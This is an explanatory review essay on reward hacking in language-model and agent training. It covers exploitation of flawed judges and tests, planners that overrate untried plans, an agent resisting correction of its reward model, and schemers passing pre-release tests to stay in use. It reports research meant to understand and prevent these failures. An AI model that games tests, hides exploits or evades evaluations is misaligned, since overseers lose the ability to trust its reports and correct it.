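With 128 responses per step, "Tuesday" had an exposure of about 0.2, a tenth of the 1.92 that was the lowest level at which anything took off in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues. But the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, was a hundred times higher in the story experiment, so 1.92 applies to one training set-up and is not a general safety limit. The experiment also doesn't show that there is no limit, because "Tuesday" still turned up about once in 600 stories, far more often than a loophole that the policy would try once in a billion attempts.

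The propensity measured before training can also change as the model learns its task. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a judge by adding a bonus for one irrelevant feature. In the instruction-following task, exploitation began at step 116 for certain words, step 301 for a particular format and step 478 for self-praise. Features that had appeared more often with good answers in the first 60 steps were exploited earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning the real task makes such features more common, so the bonus reinforces them more often. No exploitation appeared in two of their eight settings, and they suspect that the feature was too rare. The link with good answers is tentative because it rests on only six cases of exploitation.

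Sometimes a model explores so little that researchers can't get it to cheat even when they want it to. The research organisation EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems whose tests had 26 kinds of flaw. Its paper *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models learned to exploit these flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. That prompt made the models more likely to exploit the flaws even without training. Encouraging a model to explore more widely does not protect against loopholes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a prompt encouraging wider exploration delayed a language model's discovery of an unsafe shortcut in a small grid game, but once the model found the shortcut, it settled on it just as it had without the prompt.

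The rest of the training procedure also matters. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and noted when at least half of a model's answers exploited a flaw in the tests. Models that cheated more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner. The findings on exposure compare patterns that compete within a single run, so they are consistent with this result. Sampling more answers to each problem made models reach the 50% mark sooner, presumably because rare exploits then had more chances to appear. The researchers also built a simulator that learns from a few small runs how exploits spread from problem to problem. They used it to choose orderings of the same problems under which exploitation set in almost twice as late as under four ordinary orderings.

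### Why exploitation needed hard problems

All 12 main runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time. It solved the easy ones 76% of the time, and there no pattern took off, even with an exposure as high as 9.4. The training method explains much of the difference. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem and divides each one's advantage over the average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a fraction $q$, the average reward is $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. An accepted answer therefore has the advantage

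$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

An accepted answer gets an advantage of 2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only 0.5 if the judge accepts six. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of the answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit carried about 2.6 times as much weight on a hard problem as on an easy one.

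Rejected attempts also matter, because training compares each answer's reward with the group average. A faulty pattern is therefore reinforced on average only if its false-positive rate $f$ is higher than $q$. The announcement about advanced algorithms, with $f = 0.61$, earns much more reward than the average answer to a hard problem, where $q$ is about 0.2. On an easy problem, where $q$ is about 0.64, it earns slightly less than average, so training would tend to make it rarer. A score that takes this into account, $p(f-q)/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did, mainly because it ranks patterns on easy problems low. However, the hard and easy problems also came from different sources, and Lyu and colleagues did not test difficulty within a single source.

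Prime Intellect found that very easy tasks also lead to exploitation. Its model had to write a short text that met certain rules, and it could earn a secret bonus for using the word "silver". The bonus came to dominate the model's behavior fastest, after 38 steps, when the model got credit only for meeting every rule, which it almost never did. This took 47 steps with a single trivial rule, and 77 with seven rules that the model could gradually learn to meet.

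The two studies seem to disagree about easy tasks, but their rewards work differently. The mathematics judge only accepts or rejects, so an exploit can never score higher than a correct answer and offers little advantage when correct answers are plentiful. The bonus for "silver" is added to the reward for the task. Once every text in a group passes the rules, only the bonus distinguishes them, so training favours the texts that get more of it. Making problems easier should therefore help against a loophole that replaces solving the task, but not against one that adds to the reward for solving it. Deng and colleagues also found that exploitation began earlier when training went from easy problems to hard ones, perhaps because correct answers become rare towards the end and compete less with exploits.

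### Blocking one loophole at a time

Lyu and colleagues simulated closing a loophole in four runs by automatically rejecting every answer that fitted one chosen pattern. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the model had never used that pattern and exploited the same one as before. In the other two they blocked the pattern that the model had exploited, and it exploited another one instead, only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

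Based on exposure, one of the replacements should have been the fake system notice, but a pattern with lower exposure won. The notice had almost no advantage over an ordinary answer, because the judge accepted it on only 30% of problems, compared with 26% for ordinary answers.

A different pattern can take over even if nobody blocks the first. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern replaced the first, although its exposure before training had been only 0.89 to 1.46. The advantage formula also explains this. When nearly every answer in a group is the same exploit, the group's average is that exploit's own acceptance rate, and only a pattern the judge accepts more often can still gain. Exposure before training predicts the first loophole but not the later ones, so an engineer who patches a judge would have to measure the current model's exposure again after each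 patch.

Engineers can also make the problem worse by adding a rule to the task without closing the loophole. Prime Intellect told its model to avoid words containing the letter "v" but kept the bonus for using "silver". The rule made it harder to score well on the task, and the model pursued the bonus more readily than before.

Replacing the judge worked better than patching it. One of the seven judges, built specifically to verify answers, accepted each of the fourteen junk strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and no run against it led to exploitation. A larger model might still find other kinds of junk that this judge would accept.

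The evidence on exposure comes from one small model, one training method and 300 steps. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned models, and the researchers had planted the exploits. The patterns are also short strings, which a model can produce without planning. A loophole with many steps is much harder to find by chance. A policy that takes each of 15 necessary steps with probability one half will complete them all once in 32,768 attempts on average, or about once in 128 training steps at 256 attempts per step. A planner that can predict where the 15 steps lead does not have to find them by chance.

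### A plan that nobody has tried

The AI safety researcher Erik Jenner has argued that planning makes errors in a reward model much more dangerous, a problem he calls reward model hacking. His assumptions are mostly generous. He assumes that people can judge outcomes perfectly, but that their judgement is too expensive to use for every update, so engineers train a reward model to imitate it. They keep training the reward model alongside the agent, so that people can correct it whenever the agent does something new. He also assumes that the agent tries to get a high score from the reward model rather than pursuing some other goal, and that it can plan well enough to find high-scoring courses of action it has never tried. This ability could come from a built-in search, a learned one or a large collection of good heuristics.

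In Jenner's scenario, the reward model's only flaw is that it is wrong about some situations unlike those in its training data. He compares it to an image classifier. Researchers can search for the picture that a classifier rates as most like a Dalmatian, and the result does not look like a dog. Most functions that fit the training data give some strange input a higher value than any real dog. Similarly, an agent that is good at maximising its score may find real situations that the reward model overrates. As an extreme case, Jenner imagines an agent that reads the reward model's parameters, calculates which situations would score highest and brings them about. He expects most such situations to be bad for people, because most very unusual states of the world are.

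People can fix many loopholes by seeing what the agent does and correcting the reward model. Suppose the household robot works out that it would earn full marks by hanging a large photograph of a tidy room in front of the doorway camera. The family comes home, takes the photograph down and labels the picture as a fake, and the only harm is one untidy evening. But this works only if someone can still make the correction after the first attempt, and Jenner is most worried about plans that are disastrous the first time the agent carries them out. An agent that can make such plans may also foresee the correction. The current reward model can give a low score to a future in which people have changed it, and the agent then has a reason to prevent the change.

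Jenner considers several reasons why things might turn out well. More capable reward models may simply make fewer mistakes, but they would have to be right across every situation an agent could bring about, which is a stricter requirement than resisting small changes to familiar inputs. He thinks such generalisation is possible in principle because, under his assumptions, careful human deliberation would achieve it, but he adds that a model able to do this might need goals and plans of its own, which would make the model itself dangerous. Another possibility is that the top-scoring outcomes are slightly wrong but still very good. Engineers could also penalise searching for errors in the reward model, but they would have to recognise such a search, and the agent would have an incentive to disguise it.

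Jenner also considers deliberate remedies. One is to penalise anything unlike the training data. He expects this to be easier than judging unfamiliar outcomes correctly, because a detector only has to flag them as unfamiliar. In the experiments with learned world models, however, several novelty scores hardly distinguished working plans from failed ones. Jenner himself objects that many good things are also new, so an agent with such a penalty might try to stop the world from changing. Another remedy is to learn several reward functions and use their average or minimum, but they may all be wrong in the same direction, as the scorers for the robot arm were when they had learned from the same labels. A third is to keep the agent close to ordinary behaviour, but this could make it too limited to be useful and does not rule out bad plans that ordinary behaviour already includes.

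Jenner concludes that the problem is probably serious and needs deliberate work, at least for agents that can plan in this way, but he would not be shocked if it never arose in practice. His argument depends most on the disputed assumption that the agent aims for the score.

### How far the findings about trial carry over

Exposure counts the rewards a loophole has earned, but a planner can use a loophole that has never earned one. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 lies in a gap and outscores every legitimate alternative. A policy that gives 256 responses per step would produce about eight such candidates in 300 steps. Even if the judge accepted them all, they would earn far fewer rewards than the 234 or more that each exploited pattern collected in the main runs. A planner that draws 256 candidates has a 2.5% chance of including at least one each time it plans. Over an episode of 150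 steps, the length that Bakshi and Bose used for the robot arm, that chance rises to 98%. A planner that picks the highest score may need only one such candidate to use the loophole, although a planner that plans again at every step may abandon the plan after the first movement.

Propensity still matters, but it becomes the rate at which the planner considers a plan, and that rate can change suddenly. The arm's planner drew variations on a single imitated plan, so it could consider only movements close to that plan. A language model that reasons before it acts can consider anything it can put into words. If it reads the code that grades its work, an exploit it has never produced could become an obvious option.

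The false-positive rate also has a different meaning for loopholes found by foresight. It is an average over problems, so it measures how well a habit of giving the same answer to every problem would work. The judge with 35 billion parameters accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2% of problems, so a policy that always gave this answer would earn very little reward. An agent that could predict the judge's verdict could give the answer only on those 3.2% of problems. Whether models learn to represent what their judge misses therefore matters for loopholes found by foresight.

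Difficulty probably has a similar effect on a planner, for a different reason. The advantage formula applies only during training. When comparing options for one task, a planner chooses an exploit if no legitimate option scores as well, which happens more often on hard tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five trained language models on word games and puzzles at five levels of difficulty, with planted ways to cheat. Most cheated more as the games became harder, although they were not learning from new rewards. They may have reasoned that cheating was the best option left, or earlier training may have taught them to cheat when stuck.

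Patching loopholes looks less promising against a planner. A policy that loses one loophole has to learn another, which took only 10 or 20 steps, but a planner can switch immediately to its next-best-scoring plan. Labelling many of the planner's own episodes in a batch helped the robot arm considerably, but its mistakes were harmless, so people could collect as many as they needed.

A planner may also find a loophole that exists only in its faulty model of the world, the kind of error that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* analyses, whereas a policy that learns from real rewards discovers only loopholes that work. For example, the robot might plan to hang the photograph and find that it falls down. Better prediction would remove such failures, but it would also remove the accidental protection they provide against plans that the scorer overrates.

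Some models may find loopholes first by trial and later by foresight. In follow-up work, EleutherAI trained a language model on examples of cheating in programming tasks and searched its reasoning for words such as "exploit" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 35 of 56 successful exploits came without any such word, as if the model had cheated by accident. At a later checkpoint, only 32 of 192 did. The model was learning to imitate examples, not to earn reward, so reinforcement may not produce the same change. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a similar shift across generations of AI systems, from exploits that models found by chance to exploits they find after reasoning about how their work will be graded. Such reasoning is evidence of foresight in a single attempt, but it doesn't show that the model could have found the exploit without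 earlier rewards for similar behaviour.

### Measuring foresight

To separate foresight from trial, researchers would need a loophole that a model had never used in training, which they could confirm only with complete records. Lyu and colleagues' model without planted junk would be a good starting point, because it produced a faulty pattern only about once in 9,000 responses. Researchers could stop its training, then either tell it how the judge works or let it test answers on a copy of the judge, and measure how often it submits junk. A sharp rise would have to come from foresight, since the new behaviour would never have been rewarded. Giving the model more time to reason, with the same judge and problems, would show whether more planning leads to more exploitation.

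The experiment should record the plans that the model considers and rejects as well as those it carries out. Otherwise, an agent that never thinks of a loophole looks the same as one that thinks of it and rejects it. Researchers would also need to compare the scores of faulty plans with those of the best honest plans for the same task, and check whether the predictions behind the faulty plans were correct. A scorer's accuracy on ordinary behaviour is a poor substitute for these checks. In all but one of the settings where Bakshi and Bose saw exploitation, the scorer ranked plans less accurately in situations reached by hard search than in those reached by the imitating policy.

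The rates that matter for disasters may be too low to measure directly. If 4,000 responses contain no example of a pattern, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,300 at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million responses without an example. To estimate such rates from fewer responses, EleutherAI began the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards cheating, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low because most early exploits had followed innocent reasoning, which the method missed.

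## Whether training makes an agent want the score or the thing scored

Jenner's argument assumes that the agent's goal is a high score. A robot may predict that putting a photograph in front of the camera would earn a perfect score, but it has no reason to do so unless a high score is its goal. Researchers disagree about whether reward gives an agent this goal.

### Two children

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner explained the difference with a story about a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She can make him want to work hard and behave well, or make him want to do whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first both versions of the boy act alike, because studying is the obvious way to earn a good evaluation.

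The boy who wants the evaluation has a mental model of his mother's judgement, and he picks the plan that this model rates highest. Suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates time spent near him too generously. As the boy gets to know her better, he studies a little less and hangs around the gym a little more. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might discover that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilting his head by 63 degrees gets a rating of ten million from his model of her, instead of the usual eight or nine. He would draw the scribbles, since a high rating is all he wants, and for the same reason he would look for other flaws in her judgement.

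The boy who wants to work hard has no use for the scribbles, because he can see they involve none. But one of Turner's readers imagined him learning some popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would make him more diligent, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that the boy could badly overrate a plan in this way, though the boy would not have gone looking for a plan to overrate. Turner expects intelligent people to want to avoid such errors, because the errors get in the way of what they care about.

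Turner uses the term "grader-optimiser" for an agent like the boy who wants the evaluation. The term describes how an agent makes decisions, so training an agent with a grader does not automatically make it one. The grader does not have to exist. An agent could aim for plans that Albert Einstein would have rated highly, and it would then look for plans that would have fooled him. Comparing plans is also not enough to make an agent a grader-optimiser. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun wants to have fun. He would be a grader-optimiser if his only goal were to find the plan that he would rate as most fun.

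Turner distinguishes wanting good evaluations from wanting a slightly inaccurate version of good work. In Turner's example, two people are obsessed with diamonds, but one prefers pink ones and the other white. Either would make diamonds if given enormous power, whereas an agent that wants a high estimate of the number of diamonds might make none. Turner thinks the same problem would arise with a goal as simple as planting flowers, because it comes from aiming at an evaluation and has little to do with how complicated the goal is.

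### Reward as the cause of a habit

Turner also argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents that mainly want reward. He thinks reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. When the robot acts, its network is processing the rubbish, the bin and the position of its arm, so the update strengthens the connections between these. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, and it could then press the button itself. But no thought about the button has ever contributed to a rewarded action, so training has given the robot no motive to press it. If the training took place in a blue room, Turner sees no more reason to expect the robot to want reward than to expect it to want blue walls.

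Turner disputes the common view that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects agents that get a lot of it. Evolution, Turner argues, selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that want to reach the goal and agents that want red objects just as much as agents that want reward.

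Some algorithms are proven to eventually find the policy with the most reward, assuming the agent explores enough to learn what every action leads to. A person who learned this way would end up crossing the world to take cocaine. Turner points out that an agent that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself, so the proofs hardly apply to real agents. An agent that already cares about clearing up rubbish even has a reason not to press the button, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and less rubbish would reach the bin.

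Turner made this case for policy-gradient methods without planning. He expected to reach similar conclusions about many planners, but thought the answer might depend on how much of an agent's computation is search done while acting. He did not deny that agents exploit flawed rewards. In 2025 he stressed that a language model may write the expected test results into its code because similar code earned reward before, which requires no desire for reward.

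### Why a score-like goal might win

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of agents that learn by reinforcement and planning, agrees that such agents need not want reward. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he explains that they judge a plan by their learned value function, not by the reward itself. He says the two can conflict in people. Many people avoid an addictive drug they would find highly rewarding because they do not want to become addicts. Some alcoholics in effect edit their own reward function by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

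Byrnes nevertheless expects an agent's goal to be closer to the score than to what its designers had in mind. In 2026 he gave the example of an AI that earns a reward whenever its supervisor smiles. It could come to want to be nice or to want the supervisor to smile. Byrnes thinks the second is more likely because a smile is easier to learn as a concept, occurs closer in time to the reward and correlates better with it.

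These reasons make sense if the agent learns values by predicting reward. A smile is a visible pattern, so it is easier to recognise than niceness, which requires some understanding of what the other person needs. The smile also comes just before the reward, perhaps an hour after the kind act. When the supervisor misses a kindness or enjoys flattery, only the smile predicts the reward correctly.

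A small calculation with the household robot shows how much the correlation matters. Suppose 49% of its attempts leave the room tidy and earn 1, another 1% leave the toys behind the sofa and also earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The robot values a room by

$$v = w_T\,T + w_J\,J,$$

where $T$ is 1 if the room is tidy, $J$ is 1 if the judge approves, and both are otherwise 0. Both weights start at 0, and training reduces the squared error in predicting the reward. The weights first rise together to about 0.5 each. This predicts the reward of a tidy room correctly but gives a room with toys behind the sofa a value of 0.5 instead of 1. Training then corrects the remaining error by moving $w_T$ towards 0 and $w_J$ towards 1. Because the error occurs in only 1% of attempts, this happens about 200 times more slowly than the first rise.

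With enough training, the agent therefore ends up wanting the score rather than tidiness, but training may stop long before that. Even a small weight on tidiness can prevent the exploit. In the earlier example, where hiding the toys saved two steps, a robot whose weights add up to 1 prefers to hide them only once $w_T$ falls below about 0.02.

How easily the robot learns each concept has a faster effect. If its network represents the judge's approval twice as strongly as tidiness, the first phase gives approval a weight of about 0.8 and tidiness 0.2. If the network represents tidiness more strongly, the weights are reversed. Byrnes's argument depends a good deal on which concept the particular agent learns more easily.

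### What each argument assumes

Turner's argument depends on an agent having no thoughts about reward early in training. This is true of a robot whose network starts from random numbers, but a language model has been trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. It can already reason that some answer will score well, and if that answer does score well, training strengthens the reasoning. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had not understood this when he made the argument. He added that a model's training text may also include claims that clever AI systems always chase reward, and that the model may act out that description.

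He therefore considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a model that could either get the reward or complete the task, but not both, would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

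His argument also depends on an agent's early goals lasting. Brown and Young's agents kept old preferences through a second stage of training, but the task was a simple maze. In the calculation above, the robot's concern for tidiness lasts for a while and then slowly disappears.

Byrnes's point about correlation requires training to include cases where the score doesn't match how well the task was done, since otherwise both would predict reward equally well. It also requires the agent to have a concept that resembles the score. The household robot might instead learn to want a carpet that looks clear from the doorway. This goal is easy to learn and would lead the robot to hide toys, but it would not make the robot a grader-optimiser. An argument that agents acquire score-like goals therefore doesn't quite show that they aim for the score itself.

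Turner and Byrnes also have different agents in mind. Byrnes is concerned with future systems that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning and planning. He thinks today's language models get most of their ability, and much of the human tendency to be decent, from imitating human text, though he believes reinforcement learning makes them somewhat more ruthless. He also thinks an agent that did not care whether people live or die could be dangerous even if it did not want reward.

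### Which motives training can tell apart

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to put these views into a single framework. A motive gains influence during training to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. They identify three kinds of agent that could all earn the maximum reward:

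- an agent that wants reward, or something closely tied to it;
- an agent that wants something else in the long run, such as paperclips, and earns reward so that developers will put it to use, which they call a schemer;
- an agent with a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together lead to the same behaviour.

An agent that wants what its developers intended loses points wherever the reward is wrong, such as on a faulty test. Differences in reward therefore make the intended motive a less likely result of training, but they can't show which of the other three is most likely.

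Other factors must determine which motives the agent ends up with. A single general goal may take up less of the network than a long list of specific ones, which would favour wanting reward or scheming. Narrow habits work faster because they need no reasoning about reward. Varied training works against a mixture of narrow motives, since an agent with only those has none for an unfamiliar kind of task, while one that wants reward can work out what to do. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one motive for each may be enough. What the model learned before reinforcement also matters. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, many current models probably finish training without learning certain ways of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never tried them.

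Developers also select models by testing them before release. They could make a believable offer of high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward would accept and reveal this, whereas a competent schemer would refuse so that it stays in use. Such tests could therefore remove the agents that want reward and leave the schemers, unless developers can recognise schemers some other way.

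The framework works poorly if early accidents determine what an agent learns later. For example, an agent caught cheating clumsily at the start may never try a subtler method that would have worked. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the framework leaves out how an agent's motives might change when it reflects on them.

### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

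If several motives can earn the same reward, the reasoning behind a rewarded answer may affect what the model learns from it. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. They gave it programming problems, each with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to write a special case into its code for the faulty one, which the researchers counted as cheating. When they also instructed the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, it cheated 28% of the time.

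The researchers then used a language-model judge to remove every solution that cheated and checked the results by hand, which left 146 honest examples. They trained the model to reproduce these examples, including the reasoning before each answer, but removed the instruction to pass the tests. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than it had before training, and nearly as much as a model trained in the ordinary way on only cheating solutions. When the researchers kept the instruction during training, the same examples made the model cheat less.

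The reasoning in the examples probably caused the cheating. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In some, the model considered adding a special case but wrote an honest solution. Such thoughts are a response to the user's request when the instruction is present, but without it the model learns to bring up the tests unprompted. Once it is thinking about how to pass them, it sometimes cheats.

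The same examples also made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after the training, but still more than if the instruction had stayed in. These results suggest that teaching a model to think about cheating matters most if it does not already do so. They also make it unlikely that the effect comes entirely from hidden patterns in the text that only GPT-4o-mini can pick up.

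Two training runs with the same honest answers thus changed the rate of cheating in opposite directions. What a model learns to do depends on more than correct outcome labels, and by extension its motives probably depend on more than rewards. When a language model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning is part of the action, so rewarding the answer also makes every word before it more likely.

Turner, who supervised the project, sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A reader objected that the experiment tests only reasoning the model writes down. Computation inside the network is harder to reinforce selectively, because training could make the same words more likely through a different computation. The experiment also trained the model to imitate chosen examples instead of using reinforcement learning, and it included no run that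 trained on the answers without the reasoning. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

### Learning what the tests miss

Wanting a high score does little to help an agent find loopholes unless it knows something about how the scorer works. Beigi, Jin and Huang studied when models acquire this knowledge in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026). They call it PRIME and divide it into three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and working out how to exploit a difference between the two.

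The researchers trained open models from three families on programming problems. They report seven models but name only six, and they used one with 14 billion parameters for the experiments on changing the reward. The reward was the share of tests a program passed from an incomplete set. A model could cheat in three ways: return an object that compares as equal to anything, end the program before a test could fail, or add a file that changes how the tests run. The researchers measured the true pass rate with a complete set of tests, which they did not use in the main training.

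The researchers measured the three abilities in three ways. They had two language models look for evidence of each ability in the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems. They also showed the model finished solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Lastly, they looked for each ability in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads such a question. For each ability, they averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer with strong evidence of the ability, and subtracted the average for questions where its answer showed little. The difference is a direction in activation space, and they could track how strongly the model's activations pointed along it.

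| Ability | Training step at which it appeared in answers to direct questions | Training step at which it appeared in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 47 | 43 |
| Working out an exploit | 103 | 96 |

Sustained cheating, defined as a rate of at least 25% in two successive checks, began at about step 164. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the true pass rate peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. About a third of the understanding of exploits that direct questions revealed did not appear in the written reasoning.

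The model apparently found the exploit by trial and came to understand it only after using it. In an example from step 40, it returned an object equal to anything and described this as a correct solution. By step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. In its reasoning about a fixed set of cheating solutions, the model defended 82% as correct at step 40 and 14% at step 200.

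The knowledge did help predict cheating. Some checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) cheated less than 5% of the time but often showed all three abilities when asked about known exploits. Twenty training steps later, their cheating rate averaged 37%. Checkpoints that already cheated 15% to 30% of the time but seldom showed all three abilities reached only 25% over the same interval.

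At about step 180, when the model cheated 40% of the time, Beigi and colleagues copied it and continued training each copy with a different reward. For three of the copies, they fixed two of the three weaknesses in the tests without telling the model. After 60 more steps, these copies exploited the remaining weakness in 49% to 61% of their solutions, depending on which one was left. Their understanding of that exploit increased 12 to 17 steps before their use of it did.

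Another copy trained on the complete tests. Its rate of cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its knowledge hardly changed, and it still showed all three abilities on about 73% of the known exploits, compared with 74% before the switch. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained cheating returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 originally. With random rewards, knowledge fell back to about 15%.

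The researchers also removed the three directions from the model's activations while it solved problems. Cheating fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions or one associated with successful coding. The model's accuracy on ordinary programming tasks fell only from 61% to 59%. However, it produced fewer of the partly correct solutions that pass the incomplete tests, and more plain failures. The directions therefore seem to carry general information about what the tests accept, which the model uses for more than cheating.

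### Knowing about a loophole and wanting to use it

The copy trained on the complete tests could still explain the exploits but hardly used them. This shows that knowing about exploits is different from wanting a high score, just as a teacher who sets exams can know many ways to cheat without wanting to.

The switch to a new exploit is also weak evidence that the model wants a high score. The model received new rewards throughout those 60 steps, so ordinary reinforcement could have made the remaining exploit more common, much as Lyu and colleagues' model moved to another pattern when they blocked the first. The quick return of cheating could be behavior the model had learned earlier and the complete tests had suppressed. Removing the directions shows that the model uses information about the tests. An agent that wants a high score would do this, but so would one that has learned to check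 its programs against what the tests accept and has no further aim.

Reading a model's reasoning also cannot establish whether it wants the score or the thing scored. Turner points out that a model may write that it should do something "to get higher reward" because it wants reward, because reward would help with some other goal, because it has read that AI systems reason this way, or as a loose way of saying it wants to do well. A better test changes what the agent believes about the score without giving it new rewards, as moving the household robot's camera does.

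### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran an experiment of this kind on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The copies learned only to predict the text of the documents, so neither was rewarded for honesty or for completing a task. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve such a statement, or recognise a test and choose whatever would make it look good.

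Both copies then faced a programming task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. A model acting from habit should break the promise equally often in both cases. A model that follows its developers' wishes should break it more often when it believes the leadership wants it to complete the task. A model that aims to satisfy the grader should break it less often in that case.

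The models came from the reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, which was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The models evidently became more sensitive to the grader during training. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a checkpoint from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%.

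The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded honesty caused most of the change. The early checkpoint broke it less often after reading either set, perhaps because honesty comes up so often in both. Neither result explains why the gap between the two copies is so much larger for the late checkpoint.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether longer training makes a model favor the grader in particular or makes it more responsive to whatever its documents describe. They used 14 other programming evaluations and gave different authorities opposite preferences about small matters of style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, but their choices changed little when the documents described a conflict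 between two other authorities. The strength of the trend varied from one evaluation to another.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The researchers tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and a version of it that others had trained to exploit tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat. Learning particular exploits seems to have made the model more sensitive to what graders reward, even in tasks where it had not learned to cheat.

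These results are the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can make an agent aim for a score, at least if the agent already knows what a grader is. They fit Turner's revised view of language models better than they fit his original argument, and they go in the direction Byrnes predicted. They do not meet Turner's conditions for proving him wrong, because the models chose what they believed the grader would reward and did not try to influence the reward signal.

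The experiment also cannot show why a model wants to satisfy its grader. The model might want approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid modification so that it can pursue another goal later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, since both lead to the same choices while a grader is present. The two motives would probably lead to different choices once no grader could affect the model, because a model with another goal would then have no reason to keep satisfying graders.

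## Whether an agent pushes its own concepts to extremes

An agent that doesn't care about any grader can still have a slightly wrong goal. Suppose the household robot wants tidy rooms and doesn't care who approves of them. Its concept of a tidy room came from training, so it will differ somewhere from the family's. The robot might tidy much as the family would, with an occasional odd choice. Or it might work out which possible room best fits its concept and produce one that nobody else would call tidy. Much of the debate about which to expect has been about pictures of human faces, an example with no agent in it.

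### Why generated faces have noses

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looks for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk") to humanity. One premise is that human value is fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued that an AI whose goals included everything people care about except avoiding boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment.

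Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks human, yet networks that learn from photographs don't leave out the nose. As evidence, she shows eight unselected pictures from a website that generates portraits of nonexistent people. She once saw a face made of neon green goo, but she guesses that engineers could make such failures very rare. Someone who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but learning from many examples leads to smaller mistakes spread over the whole.

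Grace calls the distance between an AI's values and the values it was meant to learn $d$. This distance doesn't have to be zero, because people's values also differ from one another, and even one person might reach different values after different periods of reflection. More training data should make $d$ smaller. Grace makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to share its designers' goals, because its values could be almost anything. Otherwise, she thinks, an AI that learned her values as well as networks learn faces might carry them out better than she does.

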